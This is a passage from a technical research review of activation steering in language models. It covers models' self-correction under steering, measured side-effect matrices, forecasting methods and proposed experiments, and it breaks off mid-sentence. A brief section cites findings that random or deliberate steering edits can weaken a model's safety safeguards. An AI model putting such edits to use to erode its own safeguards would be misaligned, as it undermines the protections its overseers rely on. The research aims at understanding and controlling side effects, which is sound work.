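Models make some corrections in the text they generate. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models practical questions while steering every generated token toward an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability, with a stray reference to optics.

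Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of the steered answers, it restarted and its last attempt was better than its first. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in the four smaller models, and none of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Successful restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering rarely pushes the answer off topic and strong steering makes the text incoherent. The count includes only restarts that the model announces, so including unannounced recoveries would raise it.

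Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the off-topic beginning of an answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after a restart, because the steering continues. A judge model scored the relevance of the text after a restart at 54.5 out of 100. When the steered model continued an on-topic passage of the same length, the score was 30.4, compared with 8.7 without such a passage. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the recovery. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, but these features may respond to the text.

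### Whether this is correction in the motor sense

In movement science, an optimal controller corrects a deviation because the deviation interferes with the task. Plateaus seem more like the stiffness of an arm whose opposing muscles contract together, which resists pushes regardless of the goal.

A motor controller opposes the deviations that matter most. Where the layers are selective, they do nearly the opposite, letting a push along a single meaningful direction through more easily than a mixture. A plausible reason is that the controller can compare the body's state with a goal, while a later layer has no separate record of what the activation should have been, apart from what other tokens provide. It may therefore process a clear push along a feature as information. Llama's restarts are closer to motor correction, since the user's question supplies a goal and the off-topic text is a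 visible error. A stronger test would follow Diedrichsen's design and change the task while keeping the disturbance the same, which the plateau experiments did not do.

By Todorov and Jordan's definition, a disturbance is redundant if later layers will remove it without lasting effects, so a steering controller has no reason to correct it. Whether a disturbance is redundant in this way depends on its size as well as its direction. For example, turning an activation by 5 degrees may be harmless in every direction, while turning it by 40 degrees is harmless in only a few.

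This makes it harder to confirm prediction B, that even fairly large edits in redundant directions have little effect. A fair test needs edits as large as the plateau-breaking angle for ordinary directions. If prediction B is right, edits of that size in redundant directions should still have almost no effect.

Plateaus also make the effects of steering strength less predictable. Suppose that, along one steering direction, sycophancy changes only beyond 20 degrees and arithmetic gets worse only beyond 25. A 15-degree edit then appears useless, a 22-degree edit appears to have no side effects, and a 30-degree edit damages arithmetic. Testing only the first two strengths would miss that damage.

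## What measurements of side effects show

Most tests of steering cover a few abilities that the researchers picked beforehand, so damage anywhere else goes unnoticed. Ong and colleagues instead steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B toward one behaviour at a time and recorded the effect on a fixed list of 67 behaviours, including empathy, the use of analogies, caution with numbers and persistence in debugging.

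### The cross-effect matrix

The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For each row, Ong and colleagues compute a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts and add it at every token in a middle layer. They find the widest range of coefficients that keeps the text coherent, pick five evenly spaced values in it, and generate four answers to each of 96 prompts at each value. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then rates every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a 1-to-4 scale.

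For each prompt, they fit a straight line to the ratings of behaviour j as the coefficient for behaviour i increases. The matrix entry M_ij is the average slope over the 96 prompts. Multiplying it by the width w_i of the coefficient range gives the side effect in rating points:

Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

For example, a slope of 5 over a range from −0.04 to 0.04 gives a change of 0.4 points. The prompts include coding problems, complaints from upset users and requests for fiction, because a behaviour can change only where it could appear. Only behaviours that steering reliably changed get a row, so the three models have 52, 52 and 47 rows.

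A third of the pairs in Gemma 3 4B and about half in the other two models showed a significant side effect after correction for the number of tests. Steering one behaviour therefore changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering toward clear explanations of policy made the model volunteer more suggestions.

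These effects are far from independent. In each model, a single pattern of the form

M_ij ≈ a_i b_j

explains about 64% of the variance. Here a_i says how strongly an edit makes the model elaborate, and b_j says how much behaviour j changes when it does. An edit with a large a_i brings more initiative, more examples and more step-by-step teaching all at once, and less brevity. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern among the same 67 ratings explains only 8.6% to 10% of the variance, so steering moves together many behaviours that normally vary separately. The judge's response to length doesn't account for this, because the pattern remained when Ong and colleagues removed that response from the ratings. Still, nearly half of the significant effects owe most of their size to something other than this pattern.

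All of these results depend on the judge's ratings. A second judge from a different model family gave very similar ratings (a rank correlation of 0.93), but one human rater's ranking met the preset standard for agreement with the judge's on only four of fifteen behaviours.

### Why cosine similarity fails

Steering toward trait A often affects trait B differently than steering toward B affects A. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A high cosine between two steering directions suggests that steering toward one trait will increase the other, but the cosine is the same in either order, so it can't predict these differences.

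This can happen because the direction that induces a behaviour need not be the one that later computations read. Suppose steering toward A adds v_A = (1, 0) and steering toward B adds v_B = (0, 1), while the readout directions are r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Each edit raises its own readout by 1. Steering toward A also raises B's readout by 0.5 (v_A · r_B = 0.5), but steering toward B lowers A's readout by 0.5 (v_B · r_A = −0.5). The cosine between v_A and v_B is zero, which would suggest that neither edit has a side effect.

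Ong and colleagues tested how well the cosine predicts side effects. They set aside one behaviour at a time, fitted a line from cosine to side effect on the remaining pairs, and predicted the effects that involved the missing behaviour. The cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several variants, chosen after seeing the results, reached 22%, 23% and 19%. Asymmetry between the two effects in each pair explains only part of the shortfall. Replacing both effects with their average would preserve roughly 60% of the side-effect matrix's total squared size, so the cosine also misses much of the symmetric part.

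Raj found something similar with seven behaviours in four models, using edits of the same relative length at seven depths. The rank correlation between cosine and side effect was 0.29 with signs included and 0.04 without them. The cosine weakly predicts which way a behaviour will move and barely predicts how far.

### Orthogonal directions still interfere

In the two-dimensional example, both edits had side effects even though the steering directions were already at right angles. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested making steering directions orthogonal as a remedy for side effects, using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It compared the original directions with five adjusted sets, the strictest of which makes the five trait directions exactly orthogonal and equally long.

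The table shows their results averaged over the five traits. Each figure is the difference in a trait's rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, between steering up and steering down. The last column gives the absolute difference for the other trait that changed most.

| Model | Directions | Steered trait | Most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
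| Ministral 8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B | Orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Removing all overlap between the directions reduced the largest side effect by about 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. Bhandari and colleagues also report less fluent text, though their figures for ordinary steering come from an earlier paper. The experiment may understate how much orthogonality can reduce side effects, because the steering was very strong (a difference of 3 points out of a possible 4), which leaves little room for traits to vary independently. Some of the side effects may also come from overlap between the traits themselves, since a judge will probably rate calm, friendly text as low in neuroticism whatever edit produced it.

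Directions that are orthogonal in one layer may not be orthogonal in the next. In *ORBIT* (2026), the directions for the same pair of attributes were nearly orthogonal in some layers and strongly opposed in others. A large overlap between directions also does not necessarily mean a large side effect. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.601 between its vectors for nervousness and carelessness, yet steering toward nervousness changed carelessness less than it changed nervousness.

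Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report less interference between traits when they train the vectors in sequence, each on activations that the earlier edits have already shifted. This method accounts for each edit's effect on the model as well as the angle between vectors. However, it addresses interference between edits, and even a single edit can have side effects.

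### Forecasting with a propagation map

Ong and colleagues' forecast keeps the steering direction and the readout separate. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, compared with the roughly 128,000 answers behind each cross-effect matrix. From these they train a linear probe r_j for each behaviour, four or five layers after the edit, to predict the judge's rating from the activation. They also fit a matrix W, the propagation map, which predicts the later activation from the one at the edited layer. The forecast is

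M̂_ij = (Wv_i) · r_j

This is the overlap in prediction A with W in place of the Jacobian J. J describes what happens when someone changes an activation, while W describes how the two layers vary together in ordinary text. Ridge regression, the method used to fit W, shrinks it toward zero in directions where activations barely vary, so W would tend to miss a dormant direction.

The table shows the average rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects for a newly steered behaviour. It covers the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes detected reliably.

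| Forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probes without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probes with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probes on the actual change after steering | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Reliability ceiling | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The ceiling is the highest correlation a perfect forecast could reach, given the noise in the measured matrix. The map does better than the cosine but gets less than halfway to this ceiling. Replacing the map's predicted change in activation with the real change hardly improves the correlation, so most of the error must come from the probes.

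Ong and colleagues confirmed this by refitting the readout directions to the measured side effects of other edits. On an edit left out of the fitting, the correlation rose to 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70. A linear readout can therefore capture much of the pattern, but the direction that best recognises a behaviour in ordinary text is often not the one that best tracks its change under steering. (The refitted readouts require many steering experiments, so they can't replace a forecast made from unsteered text.)

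Among the 10% of entries with the largest forecasts, the map predicted the correct sign for 68%, 78% and 71%. Always guessing the more common sign was correct 50% to 58% of the time. But the raw cosine was correct for 66%, 75% and 67%, and a matched comparison found no statistically clear difference between it and the map. The map is better at ranking a whole set of side effects, and it covers behaviours that have no working steering direction.

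It is worse at finding the largest effects. When Ong and colleagues used it to pick five behaviours per edit, 25% to 34% of the picks were among the largest tenth of effects. Picking the behaviours that react most to other edits raised this to 42% to 54%. Some behaviours apparently change easily whatever the edit, so an experimenter who has already steered a model many times could use those results to decide what to test.

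### How much steering a capability budget allows

Ratings of style are weak evidence of whether a steered model can still answer questions correctly. Raj measures this with a behaviour–capability frontier, the largest change in behaviour available for each permitted loss of capability. Raj first chooses a layer using behaviour alone, then picks the coefficient between −2 and 2 that changes the behaviour most while keeping the loss on each of three protected benchmarks within the permitted limit. Raj then tests both choices, unchanged, on new questions. An edit passes if it still changes the behaviour and stays within the limit on all three benchmarks.

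With four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions, there are 56 cases for each budget.

| Permitted loss | Cases with an edit to test | Edits that survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

In the remaining cases, no edit both helped and met the limit, so the procedure left the model unsteered. The edits raised the probability of the desired answer by an average of 0.125 during selection and 0.124 on new data. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 edits still worked, but only 9 met the capability limit.

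Some of those failures are probably noise. An edit passes only if the lower confidence bound on its change in accuracy is above −1 point. Suppose an edit changes one in ten answers on a 1,500-question test, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the lower bound falls below −1 and the edit fails.

Losses outside the protected set are harder to dismiss. With the 3-point edits, perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 10.2 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases, but the average loss was about three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks. The effect on the target behaviour also did not always carry over from multiple choice to free text. In written answers, steering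 against hallucination and steering toward it both raised the average hallucination rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0-to-4 scale.

### Reasoning looks robust in one benchmark

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models and tested them on 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on every dataset outside the target:

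Entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² ]

Here y_d and y′_d are the scores on dataset d before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets. Changes of +3 and −4 points would give about 3.5, so gains and losses do not cancel. Entanglement on reasoning stayed below 2% for every type of target. Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and for moral and political judgments, where it exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% in the other two models.

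This seems to contradict Raj's mathematics results and A-LQR's losses on MMLU. One difference is that Siu and colleagues discarded any setting whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Their main reasoning tests were also multiple choice, whereas a mathematics problem needs a written solution, in which one early mistake can make the final answer wrong.

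Steering methods with similar effects on the target behavior can have different side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, two methods both substantially reduced unsupported factual claims. One added a difference of means after the user's instruction and made the model contradict supplied documents more often. The other added the main direction of variation among the examples at every token and made the model do so less often. Because the methods differ in both the direction they add and where they add it, the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

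### Random directions

Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient. This suggests that disturbing the activation is not enough by itself to cause side effects, though the control covered only six matrix entries and one random seed.

Raj's controls are larger. For each of 109 frozen edits, Raj tried 20 random directions of the same length and another 20 scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The average effect on the target behaviour was close to zero in both sets, which is unsurprising because a random vector is as likely to push one way as the other. But in 105 of the 109 cases, the learned direction had a larger effect than nearly all of the individual random directions of equal length. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given readout,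 so most of its length does not affect that readout.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports that even random directions can measurably weaken a model's safeguards, and *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* finds that deliberate edits can also weaken them while leaving general abilities largely intact. These findings don't directly contradict Ong and colleagues, who measured average ratings. If an edit changes 2% of answers by 3 points and no others, the average moves by 0.06, which is less than the smallest effect their main experiment could detect. Aparin and Gaintseva's rotations showed that larger random movements can also damage ordinary text. A random direction is therefore a reasonable control for the average effect of an edit, although it can cause harm itself.

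### Scoring predictions A and C

The cross-effect matrix supports prediction A's claim that side effects depend on overlap. Each row shows how a single edit changes every measured behaviour, so the edit's length cannot explain why some ratings in a row rise and others fall. Overlap explains part of that variation when it is measured with probes from ordinary text, and much more when it is measured with the refitted readouts.

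Comparing rows gives further support. The steering directions v_i all have length one, but the propagated vectors Wv_i vary in length. These lengths had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with the edits' total side effects per unit of coefficient. Differences in the edits' coefficient ranges explain part of this relationship. After adjusting for them, the relationship is still clear in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B but uncertain in Gemma 3 4B.

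In Raj's data, an edit's relative length had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss in text prediction. This seems to favour length, but prediction A also implies such a correlation, because overlap grows in proportion to length along any one direction. Raj did not measure overlap with the readouts behind text prediction or mathematics, and Ong and colleagues measured mostly styles of answering. Prediction A therefore does well on which behaviours change and in what direction, but less well on how much they change. The best evidence against length is still Luo and colleagues' comparison of two equally long query edits.

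Prediction C, that a longer edit can do less harm if it spares the protected readouts, remains untested here. Bhandari and colleagues come closest to testing it, since their orthogonal directions changed the target traits about as much as the original ones did. But they kept the length fixed and made each direction orthogonal to the other steering vectors, not to the other traits' readouts. Their result is evidence against orthogonalising steering vectors as a method of protection, but not against prediction C. Siu and colleagues' KL filter reduced side effects but often weakened the target effect too, so the comparison is not matched for target effect. Support for prediction C still comes mainly from FishBack's results on verb forms.

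None of these experiments provides evidence about prediction B, because nobody established that the random directions were redundant before adding them. They provide no evidence about prediction D either, because none compared correcting only the target readout with pulling the whole activation toward a reference state.

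## Experiments that would test the account

Most published comparisons change an edit's length, direction and effect on the target at once, so they cannot show which of these causes the side effects. Four experiments, one for each prediction, could vary them separately. All four need a model with open weights, because they involve reading and writing activations and computing gradients through the later layers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a sensible first choice, since many existing results come from it. Repeating the experiments on a model from another family would show whether the findings carry over.

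The experiments can all target sycophancy, but they have to measure it both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) steered two models against sycophancy and tested them on 64 facts, each raised once by a user with the wrong answer and once by a user with the right one. It scored each model in two ways. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three of them fell when the user was right. Those three results look more like a general tendency to contradict people than better accuracy.

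### Random, shuffled and matched directions

The usual control for a learned steering direction is a random direction of equal length, which might change behaviour just as much. One such direction is not enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the target measure by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Even with 20 random directions, a learned direction with a larger effect than all of them still has a p-value of 1/21, or nearly 0.05. Luo, Liang and Xuan wanted to test three kinds of control at the 1% level, which takes at least 299 directions of each kind, so they used 320.

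Equal length does not mean equal disruption, since some directions move the model's predictions much more than others. SteerCheck therefore also matches directions on off-target KL. For each direction, the experimenter adjusts the coefficient c until the steered and unsteered models differ by a fixed average KL divergence κ on neutral prompts. Luo, Liang and Xuan kept κ between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. If F is the pullback Fisher metric averaged over those prompts, then for a small edit cv

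κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

Solving for c gives the change in a behaviour score s with gradient ∇s:

Δs ≈ √(2κ) (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Suppose two directions each raise the score by 1 per unit of length, but vᵀFv is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. They look equally good when compared at equal length, but at equal KL the second raises the score twice as much.

The table shows the results for Qwen3 14B. The effect is the rise in the logit of the truthful answer relative to the sycophantic one, which was 4.23 for the real steering vector.

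| Control | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Draws that beat the real vector | Typical size of cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Random mix of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

To shuffle labels, the experimenter swaps the two examples in each pair with probability one half and computes the difference of means again. The concept often remains after this shuffle, which should remove it while keeping the data and the method the same. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

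Using more examples would not reduce the overlap between the shuffled directions and the original one. Suppose each pair's difference has 3 units along the average difference and 4 units in other directions that vary from pair to pair, for a length of 5. After shuffling n pairs, the average typically has about 3/√n units along the original direction and a total length of about 5/√n. The √n cancels, so the typical cosine between the two directions is 0.6 for any number of pairs. Luo, Liang and Xuan recommend reporting this ratio (3/5 in the example) and the cosines of all the shuffled directions. An experimenter could also add a second version of the control with the component along the real vector removed.

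The same problem may explain a pattern in Raj's data. The learned direction beat nearly all of its random controls in 96.3% of cases (105 of 109), but it beat nearly all of its shuffled controls in only 72.5%. Shuffled directions point toward the target as often as away from it, so their average effect can be close to zero even when individual ones work well.

In the SteerCheck experiment, random directions matched on KL had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's, so disruption alone apparently pushed the answers one way. Raj's KL-matched directions had an average effect of almost zero, but that average combines steering up with steering down, which would cancel out a push that always goes the same way. The two results are therefore compatible, and an experiment should report the effects of steering up and steering down separately.

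### Fixing the edit before choosing the tests

An experimenter who tries many layers and coefficients will find some that look harmless by luck, so Raj froze both before the final test and allowed only one attempt. Before anyone looks at the final results, SteerCheck also stores a hash of each direction's file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

The capability tests need similar protection. Skifstad and colleagues used MMLU as a blind check, but a researcher who knows the check in advance may still favour edits that pass it. A safer procedure is to publish a list of perhaps 30 tests, fix the edit, and then draw five tests at random. If the researcher chose the tests after fixing the edit, they couldn't tune the edit to those tests, but they could still select the ones that gave favourable results.

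### Prediction A: overlap against length

To test whether side effects follow overlap, the experimenter first needs the protected readout directions. Gradients give these more directly than probes trained on ordinary text, which Ong and colleagues found often miss how a behaviour changes under steering. For a mathematics problem with a known written solution, the experimenter adds the same small vector δ at every token in the edited layer and differentiates the log-probability of the whole solution with respect to δ. The resulting gradient is a readout direction that includes effects passed to later tokens through attention. Averaging over a few hundred problems gives a readout direction p for mathematics.

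The experiment then compares four edits with the same effect on the target. In simplified coordinates, the first dimension is the target readout, the second is the protected readout, and the third is a direction at right angles to both.

| Edit | Length | Movement of protected readout | Harm if only length matters | Harm if only overlap matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 3) | 3.6 | 0 | Smaller | None |
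| (2, −3, 0) | 3.6 | −3 | Smaller | Large |
| (2, 0, 5) | 5.4 | 0 | Larger | None |
| (2, −3, 4) | 5.4 | −3 | Larger | Large |

The experimenter should repeat the test with many different directions from the real model as the third dimension, say 50. That gives 151 edits, three for each direction plus (2, −3, 0), which is the same every time because it doesn't use the third dimension. At 900 questions per edit, one capability would take about 136,000 answers, slightly more than the roughly 128,000 behind each of Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrices. The experimenter should also choose the sideways directions so that natural activations vary equally along them. Otherwise, a difference between the first and second edits could be due to variance instead of overlap.

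Half of the edits can be used to fit three simple models that predict the loss of accuracy, one from overlap, one from length, and one from the variance-weighted cost δᵀSδ. The other half can be used to test which model predicts best. Prediction A fails if length or the variance-weighted cost predicts the loss as well as overlap does, or if (2, 0, 5) reduces accuracy as much as (2, −3, 4).

Another check is to reverse the sideways part. To first order, (2, 3, 0) should help mathematics as much as (2, −3, 0) harms it, although the two edits have the same length and nearly the same variance-weighted penalty. A capable model may have little room to improve in accuracy, so the log-probability of correct solutions is a better measure. SteerCheck used a similar reversal on its target. The real vector moved the score by 4.23, and its exact opposite moved it by −3.90.

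These edits are artificial, so a second version should use ordinary steering vectors with a known flaw. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a planted-nuisance diagnostic, which measures the cosine between a steering vector and a known topic direction. An experimenter could make most of the sycophantic examples about cooking and most of the non-sycophantic ones about law, then vary the imbalance. If prediction A is right, side effects on unrelated text about food should grow with the cosine, even when all the vectors have equal length.

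### Prediction B: large edits in redundant directions

Prediction B is hard to test because the experimenter must find redundant directions without simply choosing those where edits turned out to do nothing. The pullback metric G can supply candidates, but the approximation that Wang and colleagues use for large models keeps only its 50 strongest directions, so it can't rank the other 4,046. The experiment should start with GPT-2 Small, where all of G can be computed, and use tasks the model can do, such as completing common facts and choosing the right verb form. In a larger model, the experimenter can measure how much a small step along each candidate direction changes the output, without building the matrix.

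A design with two tasks avoids much of the circularity. Let G₁ be the metric averaged over prompts for the first task and G₂ the average over prompts for the second. To find directions w that matter for one task but not the other, one solves

G₁w = ρ(G₂ + εI)w

where ε is a small constant that keeps the problem stable. A large ρ marks directions that mainly affect the first task. Swapping the matrices finds directions that mainly affect the second, and directions with low cost under both are candidates for general redundancy. The experimenter then makes equally large edits along all three types, on new prompts.

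| Direction | Effect on task 1 | Effect on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to task 1 | Harm | Little |
| Relevant to task 2 | Little | Harm |
| Redundant for both | Little | Little |

If only length matters, all six cells should show similar harm. Variance measured on a common set of texts could explain why some rows do more harm than others, but not why the ranking of the first two rows reverses between the columns. This experiment is the closest equivalent to Diedrichsen's experiment on two-handed reaching, because the disturbance stays the same while the task changes.

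The edits must be large enough to leave the activation plateau. The experimenter can rotate activations, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did. They found that sensitivity, measured with KL divergence, could differ by a factor of about 70 between directions, so they had to abandon a single threshold. A test of prediction B should therefore use the same angles for every direction, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees, and report the whole response curve. Their random-difference directions are a good control. Each is the average of 30 differences between randomly paired texts, so it reflects the natural spread of activations without representing a shared concept.

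Prediction B fails if edits beyond the usual plateau-breaking angle do as much harm in the redundant directions as in control directions with similar variance. It would also be in doubt if the directions found to be redundant on one set of prompts were not redundant on the next. Fixed steering vectors would then have no safe directions to use, even if each prompt had thousands.

### Running an uncontrolled-manifold analysis

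Movement scientists would look for redundancy in the variance. Kamboj and colleagues could do this exactly for finger movements because they had defined how the 20 joints moved the cursor. In a language model, the analysis would take five steps.

1. Write 500 paraphrases of a question that all call for the same answer, and record the activation at the last token of each, at one layer.
2. Choose the task variables, for example the logit gaps between the right answer and its four strongest rivals.
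3. Compute the gradients of these gaps at the average activation. They form a task Jacobian with 4 rows and 4,096 columns.
4. Split each activation's deviation from the average into a part that the Jacobian maps to zero and a part at right angles to it.
5. Add up the squared lengths of each part, then divide the first total by 4,092 × 500 and the second by 4 × 500.

Dividing the first result by the second gives the variance ratio from movement science. A ratio well above 1 would mean that paraphrases mostly differ in ways that don't affect the answer, but it would not show that anything in the model corrects the differences that do affect it.

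The ratio can be high for uninteresting reasons. Suppose activations have variance 1,000 in ten directions and 1 in all others. The average variance over 4,096 dimensions is about 3.4, so any four readouts that happen to miss those ten directions give a ratio of about 3.4. The human data give a similar reason for caution. In Kamboj and colleagues' study, the group that practised targets in random order had the highest share of variability inside the manifold early on, yet learned the mapping most slowly.

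A simple control is to repeat the calculation with the Jacobian from an unrelated question. If the ratio stays the same, it reflects the general shape of the activations instead of the task. A stronger control keeps the passage but changes the question, for instance from the city where an event happened to the year it happened. The directions with little variance should then change with the question.

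A ratio that passes both controls is still only a correlation, so the experimenter also has to edit activations. The experimenter can push them by equal amounts along high-variance and low-variance directions, both inside and outside the manifold. If variance marks important features, pushes along high-variance directions should do more harm than pushes along low-variance ones in both places, and if it marks freedom to vary, they should do less. On the minimal-intervention account, pushes inside the manifold should barely affect the answer, whatever the variance, until they are large enough to make the Jacobian inaccurate.

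### Prediction C: three edits with the same target change

Prediction C requires a direct comparison between the minimal-norm edit, a readout-sparing edit that leaves the protected readouts unmoved, and an output-metric edit that minimises the change in the next-token distribution. All three should use the same target readout q and the same required change c. The minimal-norm and output-metric edits follow the formulas given earlier. To spare several readouts at once, let q⊥ be the part of q at right angles to all of them. The readout-sparing edit is then

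δ = cq⊥ / |q⊥|²

Let s be the share of q's squared length that the protected readouts together contain. The experiment should include targets with values of s from near 0 to near 1, because the prediction is about how the readout-sparing edit's advantage changes with s. The edit should have almost no advantage when s is near 0, a clear advantage at moderate values, and possibly a disadvantage when s is close to 1 and the edit becomes very long. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik's SKOP, which protects attention, kept more than 95% of the steering effect with vectors nearly as long as the originals, so sparing can preserve most of the effect without a longer edit.

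Edits with equal values of c can change behaviour by different amounts, because q is only a first-order guide. Wang and colleagues handled this by increasing each edit until the target probability crossed the required level, then locating the crossing by bisection. For sycophancy, the experimenter could adjust each edit until the share of sycophantic answers falls from, say, 60% to 30% on calibration questions, then confirm the match on new ones. Some edits will never reach the target. Wang and colleagues compared methods only on cases where both succeeded, which may be the easier ones, so the experimenter should also report each method's failure rate.

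Comparing methods at a single target level may favour one by chance, so Yang and colleagues compare them along whole curves of target effect against side effects. Across 23 methods and baselines and two Gemma 2 models, no activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt without causing greater combined side effects. This experiment should also include a prompt, because the ranking of the three edits has little practical importance if a prompt achieves the same fall in sycophancy with less damage than all of them.

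Two further edits test the rival accounts. The first is the minimal-norm edit, padded with a random sideways part until it is as long as the readout-sparing edit. If length alone matters, the padded and readout-sparing edits should do equal harm, and the unpadded minimal-norm edit should do the least. The second is the output-metric edit with the variance matrix S in place of G, applied at full strength instead of in the single small step used in COAST. If variance alone matters, this edit should do the least harm.

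A minimal-norm edit that does no more harm than the readout-sparing edit at moderate overlap would count against prediction C. The randomly drawn capability tests are especially important here because the readout-sparing edit might preserve mathematics but do as much damage to an ability nobody listed, which would shift the harm without reducing it.

### Prediction D: ignoring or removing a known disturbance

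Prediction D concerns what a controller should do about deviations that don't affect its target. The experiment injects such a deviation early in the model and compares a controller that removes it with one that ignores it. A-LQR provides the second kind. Its edit is eKv, where e is the error in the target readout and K is the feedback gain. The controller that removes deviations adds a second term:

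u = eKv − γKs

Here s is the sideways part of the difference between the current activation and a reference, and γ is the weight on removing it. The experimenter can raise γ from 0 to 1 in steps, adjusting the setpoint each time so that the target always changes by the same amount.

For the test to be fair, the controller should use only a reference that would be available in deployment. A deployed controller doesn't have the activation from an undisturbed run on the same prompt. It has to use something like the average activation of the desired examples, so it removes the content of the user's question along with the disturbance. If the controller were given the undisturbed activation, removing the disturbance would restore the original computation and could hardly do harm. That condition is still useful as an upper limit on what removal could achieve.

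A disturbance orthogonal to v where it enters may acquire a component along v a few layers later, and both controllers would then respond to it. The experimenter should therefore choose disturbances that the Jacobian does not carry into the target readout, and check this in an actual run. Three conditions are necessary: no disturbance, a disturbance in a redundant direction, and an equally large one along a protected readout. Both disturbances must be large enough to leave the plateau, since the later layers might otherwise remove them even without a controller.

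Todorov and Jordan's controller would correct some sideways deviations if its cost function included protected capabilities. A third controller should therefore remove only the part of s that affects the protected readouts.

| Disturbance | Ignores sideways deviations | Removes all of them | Removes only relevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little harm | Loses prompt content | Little harm |
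| Redundant | Little harm | Loses prompt content | Little harm |
| Along a protected readout | Harm remains | Loses prompt content | Less harm |

These are the results to expect if the minimal-intervention account is right. Its sharpest prediction is that accuracy in the first two rows should fall steadily as γ rises, just as heavier tracking worsens performance in Todorov and Jordan's proof. Prediction D fails if accuracy improves with γ. A peak at an intermediate value would also count against it, and would suggest that tracking the reference preserves something the cost function, as written, omits.

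Edit length is a competing explanation, because removing more deviations takes longer edits. To test it, a control version can leave the deviations in place and add a redundant vector that makes its edit as long as the remover's. If both versions do equal harm, length is enough to explain the result. Under the variance account, removal should instead help because it brings unusual activations back toward their normal range, especially when the disturbance lies in a direction where activations rarely vary.

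The linear model used to derive K could also distort the comparison. Repeating the comparison with the simpler controller from Nguyen and colleagues' PID Steering, adapted to use live errors, would show whether the result depends on that model.

### How many questions are enough

An experiment can miss a loss of 3 percentage points, even though a loss that size matters in use. Experiments are usually designed to have an 80% chance of detecting such a loss if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of questions needed depends mainly on whether both versions of the model answer the same ones.

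In a paired test they do, and only the questions where one version is right and the other wrong carry information. Suppose 10% of answers change in this way, with 6.5% going from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. Let D be the share that change and Δ the net loss. The required number is approximately

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − Δ²)]² / Δ²

With D = 0.10 and Δ = 0.03, this gives about 870 questions. On average, the steered model would lose about 57 answers and gain 30.

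In an unpaired test, each version answers different questions, so differences in difficulty add noise. If accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, the number for each version is

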